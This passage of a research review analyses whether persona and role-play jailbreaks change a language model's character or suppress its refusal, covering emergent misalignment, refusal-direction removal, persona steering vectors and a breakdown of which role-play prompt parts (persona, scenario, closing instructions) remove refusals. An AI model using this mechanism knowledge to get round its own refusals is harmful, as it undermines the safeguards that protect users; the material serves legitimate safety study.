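*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that jailbreaks usually target a particular harmful request and that researchers score the answer. Most jailbreak research therefore doesn't test whether an assigned character also shows in answers to harmless questions.

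In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a test set by giving 2,000 random prompts from a public chat site to Qwen 2.5 7B, with a system prompt telling it to be evil. In 822 cases, or 41%, the answer scored above 50 on a 100-point scale of evilness. An assigned character can thus affect a large share of ordinary conversation. The result is less surprising given that the model was following an instruction to be evil and that some of the prompts may themselves have been harmful.

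Li and colleagues mainly asked whether emergent misalignment is a change of persona. They fine-tuned models on insecure code or bad advice, then used the original model's activations to measure how similar each test prompt was to the training data. The less similar the prompt, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They found no such trend when they used prompts to give models an evil persona, and conclude that the two effects are fundamentally different.

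If this is right, a prompted persona is more like a complete change of character than emergent misalignment is, because its effect doesn't fade as the topic moves away from the training data. That would support the persona-shift account of persona attacks, and it would make features found through fine-tuning, including the toxic-persona latent, a less reliable guide to how those attacks work.

However, the way they filtered the prompts could have hidden a trend. They kept only prompts to which a model with an evil persona had already given an evil answer. Other models with evil personas would probably all score highly on those prompts, leaving little variation for distance to explain.

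Li and colleagues also challenge the idea that all misaligned models share one malicious direction. In the open model Olmo, the misalignment directions from training on bad medical advice and insecure code had an average cosine of −0.04. Ablating the insecure-code direction in the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that the toxic-persona latent was active after both kinds of training in GPT-4o. Both results could be correct, since the studies used different models and methods. However, a direction for "evil" found in one model may not measure a villain's character in another.

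Even a clear change on harmless questions wouldn't necessarily mean the character had changed, because removing refusal can alter unrelated behaviour. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared a Gemma and a Qwen model with versions from which another developer had removed the refusal direction. The models read the same reports about Polish companies and had to bet on whether each share price would rise or fall. The original models never refused this task, but the edited versions still bet on a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in Gemma and 7.4 in Qwen, and used fewer words that express uncertainty.

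Arditi and colleagues found almost no change in a few harmless answers after removing refusal, but small shifts are easier to detect over the 21,600 decisions in Fafuła's study. Removing refusal may have damaged something unrelated, or caution may be part of both refusal and the Assistant's character. Stated confidence rose in Qwen but fell slightly in Gemma, so the edit didn't simply make the models bolder.

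Tests on harmless questions should therefore look for the traits of the assigned character, not any difference. Suppose an attack assigns the model a misogynistic character. If the attacked model then adds contempt for women to a recipe, and a model with its refusal direction removed doesn't, weakened refusal is a poor explanation for the contempt. Asking both models the same harmless questions would also show how much of any smaller change comes from losing refusal.

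### Compliance without a malicious character

Training a model to comply with harmful requests can have harmful side effects without making it malicious across the board, so a single change of character may not explain both compliance and malicious answers. Wang and colleagues tested a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request. On the 44 questions about emergent misalignment, it gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, and these came from a few narrow areas. About half of them recommended suicide to people asking for help with a problem in their lives.

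After fine-tuning on incorrect advice, the helpful-only model became broadly misaligned, about as much as the safety-trained version did. The helpful-only model had little refusal to suppress, so a malicious character can emerge without an attack on refusal.

In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) compared three ways of making Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests. They trained one version to copy harmful answers, rewarded another for producing its own, and removed the refusal direction from a third. All three versions scored close to the maximum for harmful compliance.

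The three methods differed more on personality questionnaires. Copying harmful answers changed the models' responses most, while the other two methods had more moderate effects that varied by model. The rewarded version of Qwen scored close to the original on general personality but further from it on tests of traits such as narcissism and psychopathy. Similar levels of compliance can thus accompany different changes in how a model describes itself. But self-descriptions are weak evidence of character, because Arditi and colleagues' edited Llama still described itself as an Assistant that refuses after it had mostly stopped refusing.

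The rewarded models also still classified harmful requests as policy violations that an assistant should refuse. When Kabir and Tiganj told the rewarded Qwen to reflect on safety before answering, its harmfulness score fell from 5.00 to 1.00, the lowest possible. The score of the version trained to copy harmful answers fell only from 4.8 to 4.1. Kabir and Tiganj conclude that the rewarded models kept an awareness of safety that the copying models had lost. With Llama, however, the score fell by similar amounts in both versions, from 5.00 to 2.70 in the rewarded one and from 4.9 to 2.5 in the copying one.

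A model that complies with harmful requests but otherwise behaves normally fits the refusal-suppression account well. A supporter of the persona-shift account could reply that the new character is an obliging Assistant with no limits rather than a villain, and would answer harmless questions much as the usual Assistant does. The reply is reasonable, but if we can choose the character after seeing the results, the account is almost impossible to disprove.

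Persona-modulation attacks are a useful test because the prompt specifies the character in advance. If a model assigned a bigot's character complies with a harmful request but shows no bigotry in its other answers, the assigned character probably isn't what made it comply. If the model also gave bigoted answers to harmless requests, that would show its character had changed, but the attack might still need to suppress refusal separately.

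In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that a malicious character and refusal can coexist. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B on malicious answers to everyday questions about health, careers and cars. The models then gave malicious answers to other harmless questions, but the fine-tuned Qwen did not give harmful help in response to at least some direct requests.

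Prompts written to match the evil character were much more effective. They succeeded 76% of the time on the evil Llama and 81% on the evil Qwen, but only 1% and 0% on the original models. The character that Su and colleagues trained into the models clearly made the prompts work better. But the prompts almost never worked on the original models, so the experiment can't show that a persona attack gives an ordinary model an evil character.

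Su and colleagues also measured how far activations in the evil Qwen extended along a direction for evil. This projection was high during successful jailbreaks and near its usual level when direct requests failed. They suggest that the matching prompts activated a dormant character. However, they averaged the projection over the answers, so the difference could partly reflect whether the text gave harmful help. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. It is also possible that the evil character was available all along and refusal stopped it from answering the direct requests.

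## Can a change of character switch off refusal?

Zhong and Li tested this by changing models' personas internally, without a jailbreak prompt, and counting refusals. Adding a vector for a "compliant" persona cut refusals of harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B. They conclude that the models still compute refusal but that the persona blocks them from expressing it. But the vector may not represent a character, and much of the evidence for blocking has a simpler explanation.

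### Steering towards compliance

To build the persona vector, Zhong and Li wrote eight system prompts telling the model to share everything it knows and eight telling it to withhold, deflect or refuse. They combined these with 15 questions and kept about 200 responses of each kind that GPT-4o judged coherent and consistent with the instructions. The vector is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds, measured at the last token before the answer. They then added the vector at layer 20 while the models responded to 313 harmful requests under an ordinary system prompt.

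An answer counted as a refusal if its first 500 characters contained a stock refusal phrase. Any other answer counted as a "bypass" if at least one of two judge models labeled it harmful, and as "degenerate" if neither did. With the persona vector, 42.2% of Llama's answers were bypasses and 56.2% were degenerate. For Qwen, the figures were 30.0% and 38.0%.

Zhong and Li label an answer "degenerate" if it is neither a refusal nor a bypass. They describe these answers as typically incoherent or off-topic, but 25.9% of the unedited Qwen's answers were already degenerate, and both steered models answered all 50 harmless questions coherently. Many of the degenerate answers may therefore be readable text that avoids the stock phrases and still gives no harmful help, such as general advice about staying safe.

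The vector removed refusals more reliably than it produced harmful compliance. GPT-4o also scored how much harmful detail each answer contained, from 0 for none to 3 for several concrete steps. Llama's average rose from 0.05 to 0.61 and Qwen's from 0.32 to 0.99, both below the score of 1 for generic background.

### Where the vector takes effect

Zhong and Li tested where the persona vector acts by combining it with two other edits. One added the refusal direction back, either at layer 14 or after layer 20. The other removed the activation's component along the persona direction at a single layer. The table gives the refusal rates.

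| Change to the model | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona vector at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona vector, plus refusal direction at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Persona vector, plus refusal direction at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Persona vector, plus refusal direction at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 70.0% |
| Persona vector, with persona direction removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
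| Persona vector, with persona direction removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Persona vector, with persona direction removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Persona vector, with persona direction removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Persona vector, with a random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |
| Persona vector, plus refusal direction at layer 14, with persona direction removed at layer 22 | 31.9% | 69.3% |

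Removing the persona direction at layer 20 brought Llama's refusals almost back to normal, and Zhong and Li give this result prominence. But they had added the vector at the same layer, immediately before removing it. If $x$ is the normal activation, $\alpha v$ the added vector and $\hat v$ the persona direction scaled to unit length, then

$$(x + \alpha v) - \hat v \hat v^{\top}(x + \alpha v) = x - \hat v \hat v^{\top} x$$

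The added part lies entirely along $\hat v$, so the removal deletes it whatever its size. The model then runs as if unsteered, except that it also loses any component it already had along the persona direction. Refusal would therefore return under any explanation of how the vector works. Removal at layer 18 failed because the vector had not yet been added.

Removal at layers 22 and 24 is more informative because the vector could already have affected the layers in between. In Llama, removing this one direction at layer 22 undid 88% of the drop in refusals, and removing it at layer 24 undid half. In Qwen, removing it at layer 22 pushed refusals above their original level, but removing it at layer 24 undid only 17% of the drop.

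This supports the claim that the vector acts in late layers, but the vector was added at layer 20 and could not have affected earlier ones. The refusal signal must therefore form normally in those earlier layers. A role-play prompt can affect activations from the first layer onwards, so it might stop the refusal signal from forming at all. An experiment that introduces the persona at layer 20 can't test this.

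Zhong and Li also don't report the refusal projection after layer 20 while the persona vector is active. In the toy model, the vector could reduce refusals by lowering the refusal signal $r$, lowering the signal's influence $g$ or raising the push towards complying $c$, but only lowering $g$ would be blocking.

Adding the refusal direction at different layers could help separate these possibilities. Adding it at layer 14 hardly restored refusal in Llama and reduced it further in Qwen. Adding it after layer 20 restored some refusals in Llama and all of them in Qwen. We would expect this pattern if the persona blocked an early signal.

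However, the early addition may have damaged the answers. Meta's Llama Guard classifier marked 98.1% of Llama's answers as unsafe, but the other judge gave them an average harmfulness score of only 0.008 out of 1, and GPT-4o found almost no harmful detail (0.01 out of 3). Broken or empty text could produce this disagreement, since Llama Guard's input includes the harmful request as well as the answer. Zhong and Li did not include the early addition in their coherence test on harmless questions.

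The last row of the table also suggests that adding the refusal direction early does damage. Removing the persona direction at layer 22 restored Llama's refusals to 85.9%, but also adding the refusal direction at layer 14 brought them back down to 31.9%. The early addition therefore reduced Llama's refusals even after most of the persona's effect had gone, so its failure to restore them under the persona vector is poor evidence that the persona blocked anything. Zhong and Li acknowledge that the early addition may introduce a separate problem, and they base their causal claim on the removals.

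The late additions have a similar problem. With the refusal direction added at layers 22 and 24, Llama refused 65.5% of the time, but Llama Guard rated 53.7% of its answers unsafe, up from 41.9% with the persona vector alone. The refusal and unsafe rates add up to more than 100%, so at least 19% of the answers counted as both. GPT-4o's score for harmful detail fell from 0.61 to 0.22 even though the unsafe rate rose, so it is hard to say whether the addition made the answers safer.

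Removing a random direction at layer 22 left Llama's refusals at 1.6%. This is weak evidence that the removal has to target the persona direction, because removing a random direction leaves nearly all of the added vector in place, and we would expect it to fail to restore refusals. A more useful control would add a different vector of the same length at layer 20, because adding almost anything might disrupt refusal. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Korznikov and colleagues in which steering with random directions was enough to break a model's safety.

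### A character or a willingness to answer?

The compliant vector comes from comparing instructions to answer with instructions to refuse. A few of these prompts assign a role, such as an expert or a professional talking to a colleague, but most only describe how to respond. The vector will contain whatever distinguishes answering from refusing, even if no character is involved.

Xiong and colleagues built a similar vector without using a character. They took 100 harmless instructions, paired each with an opening that refuses and an opening that complies, and found the direction that separates the two. They meant it to stop models from refusing harmless requests, and in Gemma 7B it cut such refusals from 18% to 1%. Steering with it also made Gemma and two Llama models easier to jailbreak, in some cases raising the success rate of automated attacks to nearly 99%.

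According to Xiong and colleagues, steering moves the activations for harmful prompts towards those for harmless ones and makes the first few words of a response less likely to be a refusal. A general willingness to answer could therefore produce the effect that Zhong and Li attribute to a persona. Xiong and colleagues even found that a vector that makes models format answers as JSON, a standard data format, increased risk. That vector has no obvious connection to character or refusal.

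The Assistant Axis gives another reason to doubt that the compliant vector represents a new character. Zhong and Li rebuilt the axis for both models and found that its cosine with the compliant vector was 0.100 in Llama and 0.127 in Qwen. If anything, the vector points slightly towards the default Assistant. Describing the result as a more obliging Assistant would add little to saying that the model is willing to answer.

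Zhong and Li extracted other vectors that would have provided a better test. These covered eight traits in four opposing pairs: evil and nurturing, callous and supportive, hostile and patient, and arrogant and diplomatic. Adding the antisocial vectors made answers more hostile, and adding the prosocial ones made answers more attuned to the user's emotions. The two vectors in each pair had roughly opposite effects, even though the researchers had extracted them separately. These vectors plausibly represent character traits, but the safety experiments used only the compliant vector.

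If the evil vector also stopped refusals at layer 20 while the nurturing one didn't, that would be better evidence that character matters. Zhong and Li did not run a persona attack, so we don't know whether one would move a model along any of these directions.

### Changing who the model is talking to

Refusal might depend on the user's character as well as the model's. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) changed the user persona, the model's impression of who is asking, in Llama 2 13B. They report that the most effective persona steering raised responses to harmful requests by 35%, compared with 7.7% for steering refusal directly.

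These percentages are relative to a baseline in which the model answered 39 of 100 requests. Persona steering raised that number to 53, and refusal steering raised it to 42. The baseline was fairly high because another model had rewritten the requests to hide their purpose, and about 10% of the rewritten requests were no longer harmful. An automatic judge counted a request as answered if the model started to help or showed willingness to help, a looser standard than harmful compliance.

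To build each persona vector, the researchers wrote roughly 100 statements that such a user might make and turned them into yes-or-no questions. They subtracted the activation for a "No" answer from the activation for a "Yes" answer and averaged the differences. They then added or subtracted the vector at layer 13, where steering worked best. The table shows how many of the 100 requests the model answered.

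| Vector | Added | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish user | 23 | 53 |
| Unlawful user | 32 | 48 |
| Altruistic user | 38 | 38 |
| Law-abiding user | 38 | 34 |
| User who prefers coffee to tea | 45 | 40 |
| Refusal | 32 | 42 |
| Fulfilment | 39 | 33 |

The model answered more requests when the researchers subtracted the selfish vector, but adding the altruistic vector made almost no difference. Adding the coffee vector, an irrelevant baseline, produced more responses than direct refusal steering did. Some of the gain from subtracting the selfish vector may therefore come from disturbing the activations, although the model still answered 8 more requests than it did with the coffee vector.

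Refusal steering may have looked weak because the researchers built the refusal vector from yes-or-no questions about whether the model would decline to respond. The vector therefore represents saying "Yes" to a description of refusal. Arditi and colleagues instead compared activations for harmful and harmless requests just before the answer, when the model was about to refuse or comply.

The format could easily swamp the content. Suppose every vector has a part of length 2 for answering "Yes" and a part of length 1, at right angles to it, for what the question is about. Two vectors whose content parts are exact opposites would still have a cosine of

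$$\frac{2^2 - 1^2}{2^2 + 1^2} = 0.6$$

Subtracting either vector would mostly subtract "Yes". Ghandeharioun and colleagues found something like this when they compared their refusal vector with a vector for the opposite, fulfilment. The two were very similar in early layers, diverged up to layer 15, and then grew more similar again.

They also subtracted the refusal vector at only one layer, while Arditi and colleagues ablated theirs at every layer and removed most refusals in models from the same family. So the comparison doesn't show that changing a persona is generally more effective than suppressing refusal.

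Preliminary tests on Gemma 7B gave different results. The researchers counted steering as successful if it produced a response at any of the layers they tried. Subtracting the refusal vector produced responses to 73% of requests, compared with 61% for subtracting the selfish vector. Adding the altruistic vector produced responses to 81%, barely more than the 78% for adding the coffee vector.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues investigated why a different user persona would reduce refusal in Llama. They used Patchscopes, a method that copies activations from one prompt into another and has the model describe them. They copied activations from harmful requests into a prompt about the user's motives. After they subtracted the selfish vector, the model interpreted the requests more charitably. For example, it described a request for misinformation as a fictional exercise to encourage critical thinking.

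They also compared the probabilities of "good" and "bad" as the next word in a sentence about the user's motives, using

$$\frac{p_{\text{good}} - p_{\text{bad}}}{p_{\text{good}} + p_{\text{bad}}}$$

and subtracting the value without steering. The model favoured "good" more when they had subtracted the selfish vector than when they had added it.

If a model refuses less because it represents the user more favorably, the attack works by making the request seem less harmful. This is closer to persuasion, which also lowered the harmfulness reading in some of Zhao and colleagues' tests. It isn't the kind of persona shift involved in persona-modulation attacks, because the model still speaks as the Assistant.

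But the copied activations already contained the change in the user persona. A model given activations for an unselfish user and asked to describe the user's motives may give a flattering answer even if it hasn't reinterpreted the request. The reply-inversion task would be a better check. If subtracting the selfish vector made the model answer that a harmful request couldn't cause harm, that would be good evidence that it had interpreted the request differently.

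### Role-play as a warning sign

A role-play prompt might also make a model more likely to refuse, if safety training has taught it to associate role-play with jailbreaks. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this in a version of Llama 3.1 8B further trained on several kinds of jailbreak. The training reduced the average harmfulness score of the model's answers to jailbreaks from 0.65 to 0.05.

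They compared each layer's activations before and after training by fitting the approximation

$$x_{\text{after}} \approx W x_{\text{before}} + b$$

If training had changed nothing, $W$ would be the identity matrix $I$, which leaves every vector as it is, and $b$ would be zero. The researchers broke $W - I$ into directions at right angles and ordered them by how much each contributed to the change. In later layers, the first direction predicted well whether the model would refuse, so they call it dominant. The directions that contributed less seemed to track features of particular jailbreaks.

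To interpret these smaller directions, Pan and colleagues traced which prompt words contributed to each one and how much each direction contributed to the dominant direction in layer 25. One direction in layer 14 responded to words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical" and scored −0.108, meaning that it worked against refusal. Another responded to the name ChatGPT, which role-play jailbreaks often mention, and scored 0.094, meaning that it supported refusal. The direction most responsive to harmful subject matter scored 0.517.

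The positive score fits a model that has learned to treat signs of role-play as suspicious. It doesn't show that adopting a character strengthens refusal, because text can mention ChatGPT without the model speaking as someone else. A news article about ChatGPT, for example, might activate the same direction. The hypothetical-story direction is at least as relevant to persona attacks, which often involve fiction, and its effect was negative.

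Pan and colleagues removed a different small direction, which responded to an imagined scenario combined with an instruction to begin agreeably. Without it, the model largely stopped refusing prompts from PAIR, the automated rewriting attack, but still refused other kinds of jailbreak. A small direction can therefore be necessary for refusing one kind of attack. They don't report removing the role-play direction alone, so the evidence for its effect on refusal is weaker.

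The dominant direction may also track harm more than refusal. In one version of the training, the model learned to label prompts safe or unsafe and didn't have to write refusals. The words that contributed most to the dominant direction in layer 14 were about harmful subjects.

### What the cosines can show

These studies report positive, negative and near-zero relations between persona and refusal. The researchers defined both terms in different ways, so we can compare the signs only once we know what each vector measures.

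| Persona direction | What it compares | What it is compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant persona (Zhong and Li) | Instructions to share everything minus instructions to refuse or evade | Harmful minus harmless requests | Cosine −0.180 in Llama, −0.279 in Qwen |
| Assistant Axis (Zhong and Li's version) | Default Assistant minus the average of role-played characters | Harmful minus harmless requests | Cosine −0.118 in Llama, −0.060 in Qwen |
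| Selfish user (Ghandeharioun and colleagues) | "Yes" minus "No" to questions about being selfish | "Yes" minus "No" to questions about refusing | Cosine 0.88 in Llama 2 13B |
| Role-play signs (Pan and colleagues) | A change made by training on jailbreaks | The largest change made by the same training | Contribution score 0.094, not a cosine |

The positive cosine for the selfish user is consistent with the negative ones for the compliant persona, since adding the selfish-user vector makes the model refuse more and adding compliance makes it refuse less. But the shared "Yes" format probably inflates the 0.88. In the earlier example, two vectors with entirely unrelated content would have a cosine of 0.8. The selfish-user vector is also so close to the refusal vector that subtracting it can't be a wholly separate way to reduce refusals.

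A long enough persona vector can cancel refusal even at the small cosines that Zhong and Li report. They rescaled their vector before adding it and don't report its new length, so we can't calculate how much refusal it cancelled.

Zhong and Li also describe the compliant persona and refusal directions as almost at right angles, but a cosine of −0.180 isn't close to zero in a space with thousands of dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.016 for Llama's 4,096 dimensions and 0.017 for Qwen's 3,584. The measured cosines are about 12 and 17 times as large. This isn't a strict significance test, because model activations aren't spread evenly in all directions, but Zhong and Li's comparisons with a random direction all gave cosines below 0.045 in magnitude.

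Small cosines can also go with large changes in behaviour. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models towards traits such as sycophancy and openness while attacking them with simple jailbreak templates. In all but the smallest model, a vector's cosine with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in how much steering changed the success of one attack. On their fitted line for Qwen 2.5 7B, attack success per unit of steering strength is about 35 percentage points higher at a cosine of −0.28 than at 0. We can't apply that figure to Zhong and Li's vector, which was built differently and has a different length, but it shows that a cosine of this size can matter.

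The effect didn't depend on whether a trait sounded harmful. Steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights generally made models harder to jailbreak, and the Qwen models also refused more harmless requests. So an unpleasant trait can strengthen refusal, contrary to what a simple persona-shift account would predict.

Li and colleagues then removed each vector's component along the refusal direction before adding the rest. If direct cancellation were responsible for the change in attack success, this should have eliminated it. Averaged over three kinds of test, the removal reduced the change by only 15% to 25% in the five larger models. The cosine therefore predicts the effect well even though the component it measures causes only a small part of it. The rest of the vector may act on other refusal directions, or later layers may turn it into a change along the original one.

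*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) starts from the same limitation. Its method searches for a direction that can be removed from a steering vector to preserve safety without losing the intended effect, rather than assuming that this is the refusal direction.

The compliant persona's cosine with refusal might also be small because a refusal direction computed from harmful and harmless requests largely measures the difference between those requests. Joad and colleagues found that such a direction had an average cosine of only about 0.10 with a direction computed from harmless requests that the model either refused or answered. Zhong and Li's compliant vector came from prompts that told the model to answer or refuse regardless of the question, so it could be close to the opposite of refusing in general and still have a small cosine with their refusal direction.

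The near-zero cosines between refusal and the Assistant Axis are the easiest results to misread, because they could occur even if refusal is one of the Assistant's traits. Lu and colleagues interpret the axis as encoding properties of the Assistant and of the kinds of character it draws on. The refusal direction is a difference in means between harmful and harmless requests, so it loses anything common to both sets, including the fact that the Assistant is the one responding.

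Suppose an activation has three coordinates that represent whether the Assistant is speaking, whether the request is harmful, and whether the model will refuse. Suppose also that the model refuses only if the Assistant is speaking and the request is harmful.

| Speaker and request | Activation |
|---|---|
| Assistant, harmful | $(1, 1, 1)$ |
| Assistant, harmless | $(1, 0, 0)$ |
| Another character, harmful | $(0, 1, 0)$ |
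| Another character, harmless | $(0, 0, 0)$ |

The refusal direction, computed from the first two rows, is $(0, 1, 1)$. The Assistant Axis, computed from harmless questions, is $(1, 0, 0)$. Their cosine is 0, even though this model refuses only when it speaks as the Assistant. Refusal can therefore depend completely on character even when the cosine is near zero. To detect that dependence, researchers have to give the model a harmful request while it plays another character and measure whether the refusal signal still forms.

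## Which part of a role-play prompt removes the refusal?

Chowdhury and colleagues gave four open models harmful requests inside role-play prompts that combined a persona, a scenario and closing instructions. When the prompts worked, the refusal signal was weak just before the answer, as the refusal-suppression account predicts. The persona contributed less than the other two parts, but all the personas were professionals, who may not differ much from the Assistant.

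### Taking the prompts apart

Chowdhury and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B on harmful requests from two standard sets, 520 from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench. They paired each harmful request with a benign one they wrote to match its topic, grammatical form and type of output. They put both requests into the same role-play text, so any difference in how a model processes them should come mainly from the harmful content.

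The four role-play prompts cast the model as a threat analyst, a military intelligence officer, a red-team operator (someone who imitates attackers to test defences) or a historian of security breaches. The persona part comes first and gives the model its role and assignment. The scenario part presents the request as arising from that situation. The closing instructions follow the request and set out the task, the rules and the answer format.

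The complete prompts greatly reduced refusals. The models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of harmful requests without them, depending on the model and the request set, but only between 0% and 10.4% on average with them.

### Where the contrast weakens

The study measures how differently a model represents harmful and benign requests, at the request position and again at the assistant-start position. At each position, the researchers took the difference in means between the two. Call this contrast $r$ when the requests appear alone and $\delta$ when they appear inside the role-play prompt. The score is the projection of $\delta$ onto $r$, as a fraction of $r$'s own length:

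$$\rho = \frac{\delta^{\top} r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

A score of 1 means the contrast is as strong as normal along its usual direction, and 0 means none of it remains along that direction. If $r = (4, 0)$, role-play contrasts of $(3.2, 1)$ and $(0.4, 1)$ score 0.8 and 0.1. Chowdhury and colleagues call the score "harmfulness retention" at the request position and "refusal transfer" at the assistant-start position.

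The comparison is between harmful requests that the model stopped refusing under role-play and those it still refused. The model refused all of these requests when they appeared alone. The table gives the AdvBench scores, averaged over the last quarter of the layers.

| Position and outcome | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request, refusal lost | 0.803 | 0.802 | 0.746 |
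| Request, refusal survives | 0.834 | 0.739 | 0.735 |
| Assistant start, refusal lost | 0.141 | 0.114 | 0.094 |
| Assistant start, refusal survives | 0.297 | 0.263 | 0.303 |

At the request position, the contrast keeps about three quarters or more of its normal strength whether or not the model refuses. At the assistant-start position, it is much weaker, and weakest when refusal is lost. The pattern was the same on HarmBench, with somewhat higher scores. Qwen3 no longer refused any request in this analysis, so it has no refusals to compare, but its scores where refusal was lost were similar. On AdvBench, they were 0.756 at the request position and 0.067 at the assistant-start position.

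This is what we would expect if role-play suppresses refusal at the point of answering. The model still represents the harm in the request, but its representations of harmful and benign requests differ much less where it forms its refusal. Within each prompt, the assistant-start score was also lower when the model stopped refusing than when it still refused. This held in all 20 combinations of model, request set and prompt that had both outcomes. Some of these groups contained only a handful of surviving refusals, but the gap remained when the researchers excluded small groups and used one common reference direction.

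Of the four mechanisms, a weak signal before the answer points to direct suppression or prevention. But the main scores come from late layers, where blocking can also produce a weak signal. Two further tests averaged the score over every layer. In Llama 3.1 70B, the assistant-start score was 0.067 for requests that went from refusal to harmful compliance. For automatically generated role-play prompts in the three smaller models, it was between 0.045 and 0.088. If the contrast had been at normal strength in even a quarter of the layers, the average would have been at least 0.25, unless other layers had negative scores. These low averages count against the blocking that Zhong and Li propose for their compliant persona, at least for these prompts.

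### What the scores leave open

The score measures the difference in refusal projection between harmful and benign requests, not the projection itself. Suppose that without role-play, harmful requests have a refusal projection of 10 and benign ones 2, a contrast of 8. If role-play lowers the harmful projection to 3 and leaves the benign one at 2, the contrast falls to 1. It also falls to 1 if the harmful projection stays at 10 and the benign one rises to 9, but then role-play wouldn't have suppressed refusal at all. This second case is less likely, since benign requests would have to gain a strong refusal signal that didn't affect the answer, but we can't rule it out from the score alone.

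Part of the contrast between the two positions arises because each token's activation in these models depends only on that token and earlier ones. The closing instructions come after the request, so they can't affect the score at the request position. A high score there is more informative about the persona and the start of the scenario, which come before the request and could have changed the score.

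For Llama and both Qwen models, the requests without role-play included a short system message telling the model that it was a helpful assistant, but the role-play prompts did not. This is a flaw in the comparison, because removing that description of the model's default character could account for some of the fall in refusals and in the assistant-start scores.

Gemma had no system message in either condition because its chat template doesn't accept them. Its scores show the same pattern as the other models' scores, so removing the message isn't necessary for the effect. We don't know how much the message contributed in the other models. The experiment that tests parts of the prompts separately avoids this problem by treating the system message the same way throughout.

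### Eight combinations of three parts

Each of the three parts can be present or absent, which gives eight possible prompts, from the bare request to the complete role-play. Chowdhury and colleagues ran all eight on 257 AdvBench and 200 HarmBench requests and used judge models to sort the answers into refusals, harmful compliance and neither. The table shows the averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 over all four role-play prompts.

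| Parts included | Refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 13.9% |
| Persona | 73.3% | 17.7% |
| Scenario | 64.0% | 19.3% |
| Instructions | 64.6% | 26.4% |
| Persona and scenario | 23.6% | 50.5% |
| Persona and instructions | 40.3% | 50.9% |
| Scenario and instructions | 23.7% | 65.8% |
| All three | 4.4% | 80.2% |

No single part raises harmful compliance much, but any two together produce it at least half the time. Giving these models a persona alone, such as a military officer, raises it by only 3.8 points.

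With Qwen3 included in the averages, adding the scenario to the instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points, adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7, and adding the persona to both raised it by 12.4. The persona seems to matter least, but the comparison is uneven because harmful compliance was already high before the persona was added and much lower before each of the other two additions.

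Comparing the parts is fairer when each is added last. In the three-model averages, adding the persona last raised harmful compliance by 14.4 points, about half the increase from adding the scenario (29.3) or the instructions (29.7) last. But adding the persona last cut the refusal rate from 23.7% to 4.4%, almost the same as the drop from 23.6% to 4.4% when the instructions came last.

We can also average each part's effect over all six possible orders of adding the three parts. Economists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide a joint result among its contributors. The table above gives the following shares, in percentage points.

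| Part | Reduction in refusal | Increase in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 18.8 | 15.3 |
| Scenario | 31.7 | 23.6 |
| Instructions | 23.1 | 27.4 |

The scenario therefore does the most to remove refusals, while the closing instructions contribute most to harmful answers. This makes sense if the instructions specify the detail that turns a vague reply into a useful one. The persona contributes least on both measures, but its share is still about a quarter of the total each time, which is more than readers might expect from the 12.4-point figure.

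The size of the persona effect also depends on uncertain judgements. The judges marked 16% of the answers in the four-model experiment as uncertain, most of which they had classed as harmful compliance. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated the effects if every uncertain or unclassified answer had the least favourable label. Adding the scenario to the instructions would still raise harmful compliance by at least 9.9 points, and adding the instructions to the scenario would raise it by at least 17.9. The effect of adding the persona to both could be anywhere from −26.5 to +46.3 points. Errors would have to be extremely one-sided to reach those limits, but the persona estimate is clearly the least certain of the three.

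### Restoring refusal inside the model

The scores only show correlation, so the researchers also edited activations at the assistant-start position. In the repair test, they took the normal contrast (between harmful and benign requests without role-play), subtracted the same contrast with role-play, and added the result to the activations for harmful role-play prompts. In the ablation test, they removed the component along the normal contrast from the activation for a harmful request without role-play.

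At the best settings, repair restored the refusal rate on AdvBench to 100% in Llama under all four prompts, to between 92.3% and 100% in Gemma, and to between 71.1% and 100% in Qwen2.5. Ablation made these models stop refusing between 64.6% and 96.0% of the requests. Qwen3 was less consistent. Repair raised its refusal rate by 99.2 points under the red-team prompt but by only 0.2 points under the military one, and ablation lowered it by 6.4 points.

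The repair test is more relevant to the persona question than it may seem. Write $h$ and $b$ for the average activations on harmful and benign requests, with and without role-play. The vector the researchers added is

$$(h_{\text{alone}} - b_{\text{alone}}) - (h_{\text{role-play}} - b_{\text{role-play}})$$

If role-play, such as playing a colonel, shifts the averages for harmful and benign requests by the same amount, that shift cancels out of the vector. Repair can therefore bring back refusal without directly bringing back the Assistant. This fits the refusal-suppression account well, but it is also compatible with prevention. The cancellation assumes that a character affects harmful and benign requests equally, which might not be true.

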